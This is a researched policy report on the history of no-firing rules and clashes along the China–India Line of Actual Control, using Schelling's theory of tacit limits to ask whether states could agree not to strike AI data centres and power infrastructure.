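# The 2020 Galwan clash, the no-firing rules on the China–India border, and limits on strikes against AI infrastructure

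## The disputed border and what a limit on weapons is

The Line of Actual Control (LAC) is the de facto border between India and China in the Himalayas. The two governments have never jointly marked it, and they disagree in places about where it runs. Their patrols regularly run into each other there. For decades they settled these encounters without shooting, partly from habit and partly because of written agreements, most importantly one from 1996. In June 2020, soldiers of the two nuclear powers fought in the Galwan valley in Ladakh without opening fire. Crisis Group's *Thin Ice in the Himalayas* (2023) reports that twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died, many of them in hand-to-hand fighting with crude weapons.

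Few rivals have kept a limit on weapons through as much violence as China and India have. Their no-firing rules are therefore a real case, with texts, dates and breaches, for studying whether states could agree not to strike the data centres and power stations behind advanced AI.

### One line, two versions

India and China disagree even about the length of the LAC, which India puts at 3,488 kilometres and China at about 2,000. Both divide it into three sectors. In the west, China holds Aksai Chin, a high plateau of 38,000 square kilometres that India claims as part of Ladakh. India TV's *LAC faceoff* puts the length of the western sector at almost 1,600 kilometres. In the east, China claims 90,000 square kilometres that India holds in the state of Arunachal Pradesh, which Beijing calls Zangnan or South Tibet. The middle sector, where Tibet meets the Indian states of Himachal Pradesh and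 Uttarakhand, causes the least trouble.

A claim covers the territory a government says it owns, while the LAC is supposed to mark what each army actually holds. In the east, for example, China rejects the McMahon Line, which British India and Tibet agreed to in 1914, because it says Tibet had no sovereign power to sign. Yet China informally treats roughly that line as the LAC. The two governments could therefore, in principle, agree on the LAC and still dispute the territory on either side of it.

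They have not managed even that, because they start from different dates. China uses the border as it stood on 7 November 1959, when Premier Zhou Enlai proposed a working line in a letter to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. India uses the border as it stood on 8 September 1962, the day of the first clash in that year's war. By then Indian troops had spent months setting up posts farther forward on unoccupied ground, and India counts those gains. China reversed the gains in October and November 1962, then declared a ceasefire and withdrew its troops without waiting for India's consent. As a result, Crisis Group notes, no official line marks where the two armies stood when the fighting ended.

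Vijay Gokhale, a former head of India's foreign service, writes in *Stabilizing the Border* (2023) that the map Zhou sent to Asian and African leaders in November 1962 was not to scale and came without a detailed description of the line. India rejected the 1959 line when Zhou first proposed it and again in 1962. When the two governments negotiated their first border agreement, in 1992 and 1993, Indian diplomats suggested separating boundary claims from troop positions. Each side could then promise to keep the peace along the LAC without accepting the other's idea of where it ran.

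This got the agreement signed but left the gap in place. The two sides later tried to close it by exchanging maps. They succeeded in the middle sector but failed in the west, and Gokhale dates the end of the attempt to spring 2003. Crisis Group reports that each side had tried to exaggerate its claims, which is not very surprising, since a map drawn for such an exchange also serves as an opening position in negotiations.

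### How a patrol becomes a face-off

The Indian army and the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, a force under the home ministry, guard the Indian side. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) guards the Chinese side. Each side patrols up to the LAC as its own government draws it. A retired Indian general told Crisis Group that soldiers used to leave cigarette packs, tins or food wrappers at the farthest point they reached, as makeshift border markers.

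Where the two versions differ, that farthest point lies on what the other army regards as its own soil. India TV counts nearly 14 such places between Ladakh and Arunachal Pradesh. In each, both patrols believe they are on their own side and the other is trespassing. If they meet, neither can easily turn back, because an army that stops patrolling a place has in effect accepted the other side's map. The result is a face-off, in which patrols or posts of the two armies block each other at close range for minutes or months. According to Gokhale, the situation stayed manageable as long as each army knew the other's habits and kept out of its way. He blames the later rise in face-offs on China, which from about 2007 took up more forward patrol positions. Chinese officials instead blame Indian encroachment, and because the claims overlap, each side can sincerely accuse the other.

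The mechanism still works the same way. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Chinese and Indian troops have faced each other since late July 2026 near Asaphila and Taksing in Arunachal Pradesh, where PLA soldiers pitched tents within six or seven kilometres of the LAC as India draws it. India's foreign ministry said friction typically occurs when Chinese forces depart from established patrolling patterns. Senior commanders met on 6 September, and defence sources said no violent clash had occurred.

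Both armies could do far more than block a path. In 2023, Crisis Group estimated that the two sides had a combined total of over 100,000 troops along the frontier. Both countries also have nuclear weapons. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998, after which the border talks stopped for about a year. Both governments say they will not use nuclear weapons first. China has said so without conditions since 1964. India's 2003 doctrine reserves the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack, and in 2019 its defence minister said that future policy would depend on circumstances. An adversary cannot verify these declarations in advance, but they mean that neither side openly threatens to answer a border fight with a nuclear strike.

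### How enemies settle on a limit

Limited war is fighting in which both sides hold back some of the means they have. Each side has to guess where the other will stop, although enemies have strong reasons to deceive each other and often do not talk. The standard explanation of how they manage this comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) treats such wars as bargaining. The two sides want different outcomes, but both want to avoid the worst one, and this common interest gives them a reason to coordinate.

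He begins with a simple problem in which two people, without talking, each write down a claim to part of $100. If the claims total no more than $100, each gets what he claimed; otherwise both get nothing. Any division would work, but what each should write depends on what he expects the other to write, which depends on what the other expects of him. Logic alone cannot end this regress. In practice people claim $50 each, because an even split stands out and each can see that the other notices this too. Such solutions are now called focal points. A river, an old boundary, a round number or the only proposal anyone has made can be a focal point, even if the result is unfair to one side.

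Focal points matter even when the parties can talk, because a party that gives ground needs a place to stop. Schelling's test for such a place is the question "If not here, where?" Someone who demanded 60 per cent can come down to 50 and hold there, but if he comes down to 49, the other party will expect him to keep conceding. Similarly, both armies understand that troops who fall back to a river can make a stand there, but that a hundred metres behind it they are still retreating.

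A tacit limit on weapons therefore has to differ in kind from its alternatives, because a limit that differs only in degree gives the two sides nothing to converge on. Schelling proposes an experiment in which people separately write down a rule for the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if all the rules match. The rules may restrict size, targets, numbers, warning time or anything else. He predicts that those who pick an intermediate rule will find few partners or none, and that the matches will be among simple, all-or-nothing rules. He returned to the argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966), long extracts of which appear in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). There he asks why, if ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, eleven or a hundred are not. A rule that allows "a little" leads every time to a dispute over whether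 the last act was still within the rule, which "none" avoids because it needs no further definition.

Schelling's first example is poison gas in the Second World War. The European belligerents had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, and they did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Schelling doubts that the signatures explain this, since several of the same governments broke other promises. In his view, the Protocol offered a rule that both sides could keep if they chose, and they kept it because they feared gas in return. Milder rules could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells, or only after a warning. Some of these might have been more even-handed, but each would have raised questions about how much, where and when, and a failed first attempt at agreement might have ruined the chance of any limit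 at all. Japan's use of gas in China fits this explanation fairly well, because the Chinese army could not reply in kind.

Schelling's example of limits on place is the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. It resembled the campaigns of the world wars in density of fire and men, and the two sides fought with everything they had there, but both kept within limits. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. According to Schelling, its opponents did not attack the American bases in Japan, the ships at sea (except with fire from shore batteries) or the vital port area of Pusan. He thinks geography helped, because water surrounds most of Korea, a river marks its northern boundary, and the thirty-eighth parallel, though arbitrary, was on everybody's map. An army could advance to one of these lines without signalling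 that it meant to go further.

A commander who is losing will sometimes break a tacit limit, but he also has reason to keep it. No court enforces such a limit; as Schelling puts it, "the authority is in the expectations themselves". A single breach can destroy the expectation even if it does little physical harm. The two sides may not find another limit they both recognise in time, and other rules that nobody has yet broken start to look less reliable. For this reason, he argues, a government may accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to cross the line. The damage also outlasts the war. He doubted that a ban on nuclear weapons could be as strong in the next war once someone had used them in the current one, and he advised that a government which did use them should worry more about the precedent than about the island or hill being fought over.

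After a breach, the other side may also need to repair its position on the ground, and it may feel that it has to respond to the breach itself. A passage that Isegoria reprints gives an example from 1964. Syrian guns had often shelled Israeli military outposts, and Israel had answered with ground fire. When the guns fired on civilians, Israel sent aircraft. Schelling had heard that one reason was to answer one break in routine with another.

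Schelling's theory suggests where to look for the terms of a tacit limit, but he wrote that it gives no estimate of how likely such a limit is to succeed. He thought Korea and the non-use of gas were better evidence that limited war is possible than his own reasoning. His experiments were questionnaires given to small samples. Both of his main examples are cases in which the limit held, and there are other possible explanations for them. Many officers thought gas was a clumsy weapon, and Washington had its own reasons to save its atomic bombs for a war in Europe. Schelling also recognized that a state that relies on the fear of unlimited war to deter its rival may not want to discuss limits beforehand, since a war that both sides expect to stay small is easier to start.

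### Four kinds of limit

Two distinctions from this literature are useful for the border and the rest of this report. The first, between agreed and tacit limits, concerns how a limit comes about. An agreed limit is one the rivals have stated to each other and accepted. The border's best-known example is the firing ban in Article VI(1) of the 1996 agreement, under which neither side may open fire within two kilometres of the LAC, although soldiers may carry firearms. Each side keeps a tacit limit because it expects the other to do the same. The border's tacit limit is the wider and partly unwritten practice of not using firearms in any face-off, which is older than the ban.

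A negotiated rule can be more complicated than a tacit one. Negotiators can write down any number, but two kilometres is a matter of degree, and armies that communicated only by their actions would probably not have arrived at it. Soldiers can arrive at "nobody shoots" without negotiators. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates a tacit limit with two street gangs that fight with fists and stones but not with knives or guns, which closely resembles the fighting at Galwan.

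The second distinction is between weapon rules, such as the firing ban, which restrict the means a side may use, and target rules, which restrict what or where it may attack. The closest thing to an agreed target rule on the border is the buffer zone, a strip that both sides agree not to patrol, which keeps soldiers out whatever they are carrying. Crisis Group describes several that the two armies set up where they had clashed in 2020. A tacit example is a habit that Gokhale describes from the quieter years, when both armies refrained from setting up a new presence in disputed pockets. The example is not purely tacit, since Crisis Group says the agreements also restricted building and camping in at least some of these areas.

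By Schelling's reasoning, the limit on weapons should hold better on this border than the limit on place. A gunshot is a distinct event that everyone present can hear. The LAC is a very poor focal point because the two sides share no map of it, and a patrol can cross one side's version of the line while staying behind the other's. Limits on place were much clearer in Korea, where they could follow a river and a parallel.

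AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supply and networks used to train and run advanced AI, has no such history of restraint so far. Some strategists even propose that states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects to deter it from seeking AI dominance, an approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could be a cyberattack or a kinetic strike, which is a physical attack with a weapon such as a missile, drone or bomb. Could rivals who make such threats also limit the weapons or targets, either by agreement or tacitly? And would both sides recognise any feature of an attack on a data centre as readily as border patrols recognise a gunshot?

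## How shooting stopped before it was banned, 1962 to 1993

Indian and Chinese border troops kept shooting at each other for several years after the 1962 war. Gunfire became rare after 1967, and no exchange of fire is publicly known between October 1975 and 2020. The first border agreement dates from 1993 and the firing ban from 1996, so no written rule can explain why the border stayed quiet for most of the two decades after 1975.

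### After the 1962 war

Within a year of withdrawing, China had set up 26 posts on the disputed ground, according to *Wars, Fought and Unfought* (Balazs, 2021), a thesis based on Chinese memoirs and Indian archives. China called the posts civilian, but 22 of them stood inside a zone that its own 1962 proposals would have demilitarised. India nearly doubled its forces along the border, and neither country had an ambassador in the other's capital.

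In September 1965, while India was at war with Pakistan, China gave India three days to remove military structures that it said were on Chinese soil. The dispute centred on the border between Tibet and Sikkim, a small Himalayan kingdom under Indian protection. Indian troops left one pass there, Jelep La, and the Chinese occupied it. Major General Sagat Singh refused an order to pull back from the neighbouring pass, Nathu La. According to a Chinese account carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, three Indian soldiers died in an exchange of fire in Tibet that November.

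In 1965, Chinese troops on this stretch already had orders not to fire first, provoke the Indians, give any impression of weakness, cross the border as China drew it, or leave traces behind. Balazs takes this list from the memoir of Ma Xuezheng, an officer of the regiment there. These were rules of engagement, an army's own orders on when its soldiers may use force. India had not agreed to them and may not have known of them. It is hard to see how a soldier could always avoid both provoking the Indians and looking weak, particularly if they started building something in front of him.

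### Nathu La and Cho La, 1967

In August 1967 India started building a fence at Nathu La. The two armies' posts there were barely thirty yards apart, and the sentries in the middle stood about a metre from each other, Sheru Thapliyal writes in *The Nathu La skirmish*. He served nearby as a young artillery officer and later commanded the Indian brigade at the pass. Patrols argued almost daily. China broadcast propaganda across the border through 27 loudspeakers (The Week, 2026), and India broadcast back.

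On 13 August Chinese soldiers began digging trenches on ground that India considered part of Sikkim. Sagat Singh decided to mark the border with barbed wire, hoping that a visible line would calm things down. Schelling's theory gives the idea some support, since a fence is a very clear place to stop. But India alone had chosen its route, and the Chinese tried to halt the work.

A brawl on 7 September left the Chinese political commissar with a broken nose and broken glasses. On the morning of 11 September Indian engineers came back with iron pickets, and the commissar told the Indian battalion commander, Rai Singh, to stop the work. Singh had orders not to give way. A second scuffle followed, after which the Chinese walked back to their bunkers and the engineers carried on. A few minutes later, Thapliyal writes, someone on the Chinese side blew a whistle and machine guns opened fire on men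 who had no cover. He says nearly seventy Indians died within ten minutes.

Chinese artillery joined in within half an hour. Indian artillery observers had to wait for permission before their guns could return fire. But they held the higher ground, and once permission came they could direct fire onto bunkers that the Chinese had thought safe behind the pass. The shelling went on for three days. On 14 September China threatened to use its air force if the shelling did not stop, and an uneasy ceasefire followed.

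Beijing said India had attacked first. *Crime Evidence Of Indian Aggressor Troops' Armed Attack Upon China* (1967), a captioned press photograph in the archive of the Society for Anglo-Chinese Understanding (SACU), shows bodies at the pass. According to the caption, Indian troops crossed the border under artillery cover and the Chinese guards struck back in self-defence. The caption places the wire 3 metres inside China and two of the bodies 14 and 18 metres inside. Thapliyal says the Chinese dragged bodies across at night. When China handed over 14 of them, the Indian officer signed a list describing them as left behind by intruders, Dawn reported, and an Indian spokesman said one of the 14 was still alive.

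The second clash came on 1 October at Cho La, a few kilometres to the north. According to India's defence minister, in the *Written Answers* (1967) of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the Chinese disputed India's right to a position and a scuffle broke out. A Chinese soldier bayoneted an Indian, and the Indian sentry bayoneted two Chinese. The Chinese then opened fire with machine guns, recoilless guns and mortars, the Indians fired back, and the fighting ended by 4:15 p.m. China again said that Indian troops had crossed the border and attacked. According to Balazs's Chinese sources, the quarrel at Cho La had begun some weeks earlier, when a Chinese platoon took an Indian outpost in the pass in a firefight that summer. The minister told parliament that India had always controlled the disputed position.

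The casualty figures are claims by interested parties. The minister gave India's losses at both passes as 88 killed and 163 wounded, and estimated China's at about 300 "killed and wounded" at Nathu La and 40 at Cho La. China claimed to have killed 65 Indians at Nathu La and 36 at Cho La, and admitted losing 32 dead at Nathu La. The Indian estimate has since grown. An official Indian history quoted by The Tribune puts the number of Chinese killed or wounded at Nathu La at 400, while The Hindu mentions estimates of 400 killed. The two governments' figures for the Indian dead are fairly close. China's figure of 32 dead might just be compatible with the minister's original estimate, but not with 400 dead.

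These clashes are the closest comparison to Galwan. Soldiers of the same two armies came to blows over a small piece of ground, no agreement limited the fighting, and it escalated from fists to artillery within an hour. The comparison is weaker because the Chinese had been under orders not to fire first only two years before. Either those orders had lapsed, or someone overrode them, or (if Beijing's version is right) the Indians fired first. It is also unclear whether Beijing authorised the attack. Premier Zhou Enlai afterwards told the troops to fire only if fired upon.

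The fighting did stay small in other ways. It remained at the two passes, and China never carried out its threat to use aircraft. In *How the U.S. viewed the 1967 Sikkim skirmishes between India and China* (2017), Tanvi Madan, a historian of Indian foreign policy, describes how U.S. officials followed the clashes day by day for signs of a larger war. She writes that Indian officials told the Americans they thought the Chinese action was local but deliberate. The press was less sure, because similar incidents had preceded the 1962 war.

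### Tulung La, 1975

The next known deaths came eight years later at Tulung La, a remote pass in what is now Arunachal Pradesh. Both governments agreed that Chinese personnel had shot dead four Indians there on 20 October 1975. India said about forty Chinese had ambushed a patrol of five from the Assam Rifles, a paramilitary force, well inside Indian territory and on a route it had patrolled for years. China said the Indians had crossed the line, ignored repeated warnings from civilian checkpost staff and opened fire, and that its people had fired back in self-defence. Both statements appear in *The Tulung-la Killing*, a blog post by Arpi (2025), who considers the Chinese one an obvious lie.

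A US State Department cable places the ambush 500 metres south of the pass. It describes a patrol of six, two of whom escaped, and several hundred rounds fired from behind stone walls that the Chinese had built on the Indian side. The Hindu makes clear that the Americans got these details from a senior Indian military intelligence officer, so the cable does not independently confirm India's version, although ThePrint's *1975 Arunachal ambush* presents it as support. A later allegation that the Chinese tortured the four men appears in *Tulung La, 1975*, alongside the journalist Nitin Gokhale's interview with Baliram Shah, the officer who had to retrieve the bodies. In the Indian statement that Arpi quotes, India complains of unprovoked firing and deliberate killing but does not mention torture.

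Both governments handled the incident much more quietly than the 1967 clashes. By China's account, it protested privately on 22 October and offered to return the bodies, and an Indian representative signed for them on 28 October. China made no public comment until India had spoken on 1 November. A CIA note reprinted by Arpi described the Chinese reply as far milder than the statements of 1967, with unusual emphasis on keeping the status quo and avoiding armed conflict. No artillery duel followed, though restraint may not be the only reason, since the few men on this remote pass did not have artillery behind them as the troops at Nathu La did.

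The phrase "no shot in 45 years", which became common in 2020, counts from the shooting at Tulung La in October 1975. Indian writers have often counted from 1967 instead. IDSA's *Lessons from Somdurong Chu Incident*, a 2013 commentary from a defence think tank in New Delhi, claims that, apart from Nathu La, nobody had fired a shot in 46 years. Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, told The Hindu that this does not match the facts. Even the 45-year claim cannot be confirmed, because the public learned of the four deaths at Tulung La only after twelve days, and a stray shot that hit nobody might never have been reported. It is safer to say that no soldier is known to have died by gunfire on the border after October 1975.

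### Sumdorong Chu, 1986–87

The Sumdorong Chu is a stream north of Tawang, close to where the 1962 war began. According to IDSA, the area around it was considered neutral after the war, and India did not monitor it until 1980. StratNews Global's *Sumdorong Chu Episode* describes the pasture there, Wangdung, as a "no-go" area for the Indian army, because a patrol would have been a provocation. India resumed patrols in 1981 and by 1984 had a paramilitary post there, which it manned in summer and left empty in winter.

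In June 1986 an Indian patrol found about 40 Chinese soldiers building permanent structures. Another 200 soon arrived, supplied by mule and later by helicopter. India offered not to return the following summer if China withdrew, which would have made the place neutral again. China refused. India then flew a brigade to Zimithang, the nearest helipad, and occupied the ridges above the Chinese camp. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, sent word through the visiting American defence secretary that it was time to "teach India a lesson".

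IDSA puts the Chinese reinforcements at 20,000 men, with guns and helicopters. India moved up to three divisions into the area around Wangdung and had almost 50,000 troops in Arunachal Pradesh. From October 1986 to March 1987 it also held a large air and land exercise called Chequerboard. Meanwhile, India made Arunachal Pradesh, which China claims, a full state. Neither side opened fire, although a fence had been enough to start the shooting in 1967.

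Two Indian ministers carried conciliatory messages to Beijing in April and May 1987. In August the field commanders met at the site and agreed to move their posts apart, and in November, at border talks, the two governments called for an end to the military confrontation. ThePrint reports that the standoff took nine years in all to resolve, without any violence. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi went to Beijing in December 1988, and the two countries set up a joint working group on the boundary. India's defence minister, Sharad Pawar, followed in July 1992. The Stimson Center (1998) attributes the 1993 agreement to a rapprochement that began with a summit in Beijing in September 1993 between Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and China's premier, Li Peng. The standoff gave the agreement's negotiators a recent and rather frightening example of two armies competing for an empty pasture, and of how they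 could back out of it.

### Why the border stayed quiet

Poor access to the Himalayan frontier probably accounts for a good part of the quiet, because fewer roads and patrols meant fewer face-offs. By IDSA's account, India had neglected its north-eastern border region for years and turned to roads and airfields only after Sumdorong Chu. Arpi notes that a proper road reached the villages below Tulung La only recently. But remoteness does not explain what happened when soldiers did meet. Four men died at Tulung La, one of the most remote places on the border. At Nathu La the posts stayed where they were after 1967, and Thapliyal describes Chinese soldiers who later came over to ask for cigarettes, rum and tea. In 1986 both armies moved thousands of men close to each other and still did not fire.

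India and China also had other priorities. They exchanged ambassadors again in 1976, India's foreign minister visited China in 1979, and border talks began in 1981. Balazs, who offers the most developed argument of this type, says China attacked over a fence in 1967 but only massed troops in 1986 because its leaders felt less threatened the second time. In 1967 China faced both the United States and the Soviet Union as enemies, and the Cultural Revolution had weakened Mao's position at home. By 1986 the great powers were much less of a danger, although Deng still had rivals in the party. Balazs argues that a leader in that position wants to look tough without starting a war.

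This argument fits the two crises well but the years between them less well, because gunfire became rare before relations improved. The loudspeakers on the Sikkim border kept broadcasting until 1973, six years after the artillery stopped. The argument also concerns decisions made in Beijing, but a sergeant can fire the first shot in a scuffle.

Thapliyal argues more simply that India taught China a lesson in 1967 and the border has been peaceful ever since. IDSA says something similar about India's show of force in 1986–87. This is surely partly right, since each army had by then hurt the other badly and could expect to be hurt in return. But the lesson of 1967 does not easily explain Tulung La in 1975, if that was a Chinese ambush. Arpi, who is just as sympathetic to India, reads 1975 as Chinese revenge for 1967. The 1967 defeat explains little if it can account for both why China stopped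 shooting and why it shot again. Fear of another war is more convincing as a reason why neither government let an incident escalate, and the quiet handling of Tulung La supports this.

Nuclear deterrence is the explanation that fits the dates worst. China already had nuclear weapons when the shooting started at Nathu La, and had tested a hydrogen bomb a few months earlier. India's 1974 nuclear test did not prevent the deaths at Tulung La, and India had no declared arsenal from 1975 to 1993. China's bomb may have made Indian leaders more careful about a large war, but mutual nuclear deterrence cannot have started the habit of holding fire.

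The shooting stopped before the written agreements were signed, so they cannot be why it stopped. The timing also makes nuclear weapons an unlikely cause. The remaining possible causes overlapped for most of the period, so timing cannot separate them. Nor can it show that the soldiers were keeping a tacit limit, because two armies that seldom met would also have seldom fired at each other. In both 1967 and 1975, each government insisted that the other had fired first. This is weak evidence of a shared expectation, since governments almost everywhere say the same. The Sumdorong Chu standoff is better evidence, because the troops there had the weapons, the numbers and a quarrel. But published accounts of it do not describe a brawl like the one at Nathu La, so they do not show whether men who were already hitting each other would hold their fire.

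## What the written rules forbid and what they leave open, 1993 to 2013

Between 1993 and 2013 India and China signed four texts on how their troops should behave along the LAC. The texts prohibit force in general and firing near the line, but none forbids a soldier to carry a rifle. They leave much of the rest to later talks, several of which failed. The texts therefore do not fully explain why guns stayed out of the fight at Galwan, though accounts of the clash often credit them with this. Kumar's *India-China Border Agreements*, for instance, says that the practice of not using weapons at the LAC "flows from such agreements", but the shooting had largely stopped before 1993.

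### The 1993 agreement

India and China signed the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* in Beijing on 7 September 1993. In its first article, they promised not to use or threaten force against each other "by any means", and to respect the LAC and keep all their activities on their own side of it. If one side's soldiers cross the line and the other side cautions them, they must pull back at once.

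The duty to pull back works only where both sides know where the line is. Gokhale writes in *India's negotiations with China* that China wanted the text to refer to the "LAC of 7 November 1959" and India refused. The negotiators instead agreed that, "when necessary", they would jointly check the segments on which they differed. India could point to this clause as evidence that it had not accepted the 1959 line, although Gokhale concedes that the wording did not conclusively reject it. He explains that India was fighting militants in Punjab and in Jammu and Kashmir and wanted a quieter northern border.

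Most of the other articles commit the two governments to later negotiations on troop ceilings, staged reductions, limits on exercises and verification, with a group of diplomats and officers to prepare the details. In August 1995 the governments agreed to dismantle the four military posts that stood closest together on the border. Singh, in *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*, credits the 1993 agreement with "actual disarmament", citing these posts. That seems a strong phrase for four posts, although dismantling them did reduce the risk of a clash.

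### Tanks, exercises and aircraft

The second agreement, which Singh reprints in full, is much more specific, and most of the articles after the first deal with particular kinds of activity. The two governments signed it in New Delhi on 29 November 1996, during Jiang Zemin's visit, the first to India by a Chinese head of state. It took effect in August 1997. Singh reports that commentators in both countries called it the first "No War" pact between India and China. Under Article I, neither side may use its military capability against the other, and troops stationed along the LAC may not attack the other side or threaten it with their activities.

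Article III covers tanks, infantry combat vehicles, guns of 75 millimetres or more, mortars of 120 millimetres or more, and surface-to-surface and surface-to-air missiles. The two sides were to exchange data on these heavy weapons and on their troops, and then agree on a ceiling for each zone. The ceilings had to give both sides "mutual and equal security" and take account of terrain, roads and the time each army would need to bring up reinforcements.

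This is a sensible standard, but it makes a deal hard to reach. An army with good roads can keep its tanks far back and still get them to the border quickly, so a low ceiling does little to weaken it. An army with poor roads will want more tanks near the line to be equally safe, and the other side will see that as a demand for superiority. Hooda (2023), a retired Indian lieutenant general, writes in *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control* that the two countries never followed through on the talks to reduce forces, and that China has better infrastructure along the whole line. *Making progress on normal ties after border peace* (The Indian Express, May 2026) put the number of troops still deployed in the Ladakh region at about 50,000 on each side. Without agreed numbers, Article III has no practical effect. An army that moved a hundred tanks up to the line might break the general promise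 not to threaten its neighbour, but it would not exceed any ceiling.

Article IV limits exercises, which had added to the tension in 1986 and 1987. Both sides must avoid exercises of more than one division, about 15,000 troops, "in close proximity" to the LAC. If one side holds such an exercise, it may not point the main force towards the other. A side holding an exercise larger than a brigade, about 5,000 troops, must give notice of the type, level, duration and units involved. The negotiators did not fix a notice period until 2005, when they chose 15 days. They never defined "close proximity", so an army that has given no notice can always argue that its exercise was too far away to count.

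Article V is more exact about aircraft. Combat aircraft, including reconnaissance planes, military trainers and armed helicopters, may not fly within ten kilometres of the LAC. A side that needs to fly them there must first tell the other side, through diplomats, the number and type of aircraft, their height, and the time and coordinates of the flight. Unarmed transport planes, survey aircraft and helicopters may fly up to the line, but no military aircraft may cross it without permission.

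### Opening fire and carrying guns

Article VI(1) bans firing within two kilometres of the LAC. The same sentence prohibits blasting, the use of hazardous chemicals, hunting with guns or explosives, and "biodegradation". The Chinese version, which the two governments signed as *关于在中印边境实际控制线地区军事领域建立信任措施的协定*, shows that this odd term means damage to the environment.

The article's stated purpose is to prevent dangerous military activities. It bans hunting and blasting alongside firing, which suggests that the negotiators were at least as worried about accidents and false alarms as about battle, since a nervous sentry can mistake a hunter's shot or a road crew's explosives for an attack. The exceptions fit this reading. Soldiers may practise as usual on small-arms ranges within two kilometres of the line. Engineers may blast there for development work if they tell the other side, preferably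 five days ahead. Armies may also train with live ammunition near the line, provided they take care that no bullet or missile lands on the other side.

The article has no exception for self-defence. After Galwan, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, and the retired general H. S. Panag disagreed publicly about the rule's scope.

Neither the 1996 agreement nor the 2005 Protocol that followed it forbids soldiers from bringing guns to a face-off. Das (2014), in *Border Defence Cooperation Agreement*, assumes that patrols are armed and gives this as a reason why a peaceful encounter could turn violent. Loading a rifle does not breach the firing ban, although aiming it at someone would presumably count as a threat of force.

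A ban on firing is easier to monitor than a ban on carrying guns, because everyone present hears a shot. To enforce a ban on guns, each army would have to search the other's patrols, and a soldier who hid a pistol would have a great advantage over those who obeyed. Under a firing ban, both sides also keep the means to answer a breach immediately, which gives each a reason not to commit one, as with poison gas in the Second World War. But a frightened soldier with a gun can break the ban in a second.

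No clause of the 1996 or 2005 text mentions clubs, stones or iron bars, but the general ban on force covers them. A soldier who hits another with an iron bar breaks the rules just as one who shoots him does. The ban on force is much harder to apply than the ban on firing, though, because patrols that block each other on a narrow path are already close to using force, and nobody can say exactly when leaning becomes pushing, or pushing becomes a blow. A soldier can hit back a little harder each time without feeling that he has broken a rule, whereas the first shot is unmistakable. The clash at Galwan fits this pattern, since soldiers fought with clubs and stones but did not fire.

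### Two kilometres from which line?

The two governments disagree about where the LAC runs, so in places they also disagree about where the firing ban applies. Suppose their versions of the line run parallel, three kilometres apart, with China's nearer to India and India's nearer to China. Each army then regards the strip between the lines as its own.

An Indian soldier who walks half a kilometre into the strip from the Indian side is half a kilometre from the LAC on China's map and two and a half kilometres from it on India's. If he fires there, he breaks the ban on China's map but not on India's. After another kilometre he is within two kilometres of both lines, so the ban applies on either map. The two no-firing bands overlap for one kilometre in the middle of the strip.

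If the two versions of the line are five kilometres apart, each band still reaches only two kilometres into the strip between them. This leaves a kilometre in the middle where a soldier is outside the firing ban on either map.

| Distance between the two versions | Position in the strip, measured from China's version | Within 2 km on China's map? | Within 2 km on India's map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 0 to 1 km | Yes | No |
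| 3 km | 1 to 2 km | Yes | Yes |
| 3 km | 2 to 3 km | No | Yes |
| 5 km | 0 to 2 km | Yes | No |
| 5 km | 2 to 3 km | No | No |
| 5 km | 3 to 5 km | No | Yes |

In general, the bands overlap if the two versions are less than four kilometres apart and leave a gap if they are farther apart. Such gaps probably exist, since Hooda describes the disputed ground at Depsang, in Ladakh, as too large for a buffer zone to be practical. A soldier who fired in the gap would still break the general bar on force, but his government could truthfully deny that he had broken Article VI(1).

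The example follows the English text, which prevails if the versions differ, as they do here. The Chinese text forbids either side to fire within two kilometres of the LAC on its own side. Taken literally, this does not cover a soldier who has crossed the line, but the English wording does.

The negotiators included a distance in the weapons rule, which made it depend on a map that the two sides did not share. The wider no-firearms practice avoids this problem because it applies wherever a face-off happens.

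### How far the maps got

China and India recognised in Article X of the 1996 agreement that some provisions would work fully only once they had a common understanding of the LAC, and they promised to exchange maps of the entire line "as soon as possible".

Outlook's *Fearful Asymmetry* describes the steps China and India planned. Each side would explain where it thought the LAC lay, they would exchange sample maps at an agreed scale, and experts would discuss the differences and then confirm the line. Any stretch where the maps matched would be settled.

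India and China started with the middle sector, the least disputed, and even that took four years. In *Indo-Sino Border Talks* (2000), a written answer to parliament, India's Ministry of External Affairs reported that experts had exchanged maps of this sector in Beijing on 13 and 14 November 2000 and would compare them next. According to Gokhale, the two sides had completed the exchange by March 2002. That June they showed each other their maps of the western sector but did not exchange them. They did not show each other maps of the eastern sector.

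According to an Indian foreign ministry statement in Scroll.in's *India rejects China’s 1959 interpretation of Line of Actual Control in Ladakh*, the work stopped in 2003 because the Chinese side was unwilling to pursue it. Gokhale agrees but notes that no public Chinese source clearly explains why. He also mentions a report that the brief look at the western maps had revealed many more points of difference than before. In a July 2020 article in The Hindu, cited by Kumar, China's ambassador in New Delhi offered his own reason, that clarifying the LAC could create new disputes.

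This argument has some merit, since each side exaggerates its claims for such an exchange, and those claims remain if the talks collapse. But leaving the line unclear did not prevent new disputes. Hooda reports that the two governments had identified eight "agreed disputed areas" in the 1990s, and that the number rose to 23 as roads improved and patrols reached more places. An agreed map, or even an agreed list of places where the maps differed, would have made it harder to add new disputed areas.

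In April 2005 the two governments turned to the separate question of the final boundary and agreed, in Kumar's summary, that it should follow well-defined and easily identifiable natural features. They have not yet chosen those features. Hindustan Times' *India, China agree on early boundary delimitation push in new 8-point consensus* reports that in August 2026 a year-old expert group on the boundary still had to agree on its terms of reference. The two sides also discussed how to improve understanding of the LAC in "appropriate areas". In November, military commanders were still discussing "outstanding issues" along the line, according to Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders’ talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC* (2026).

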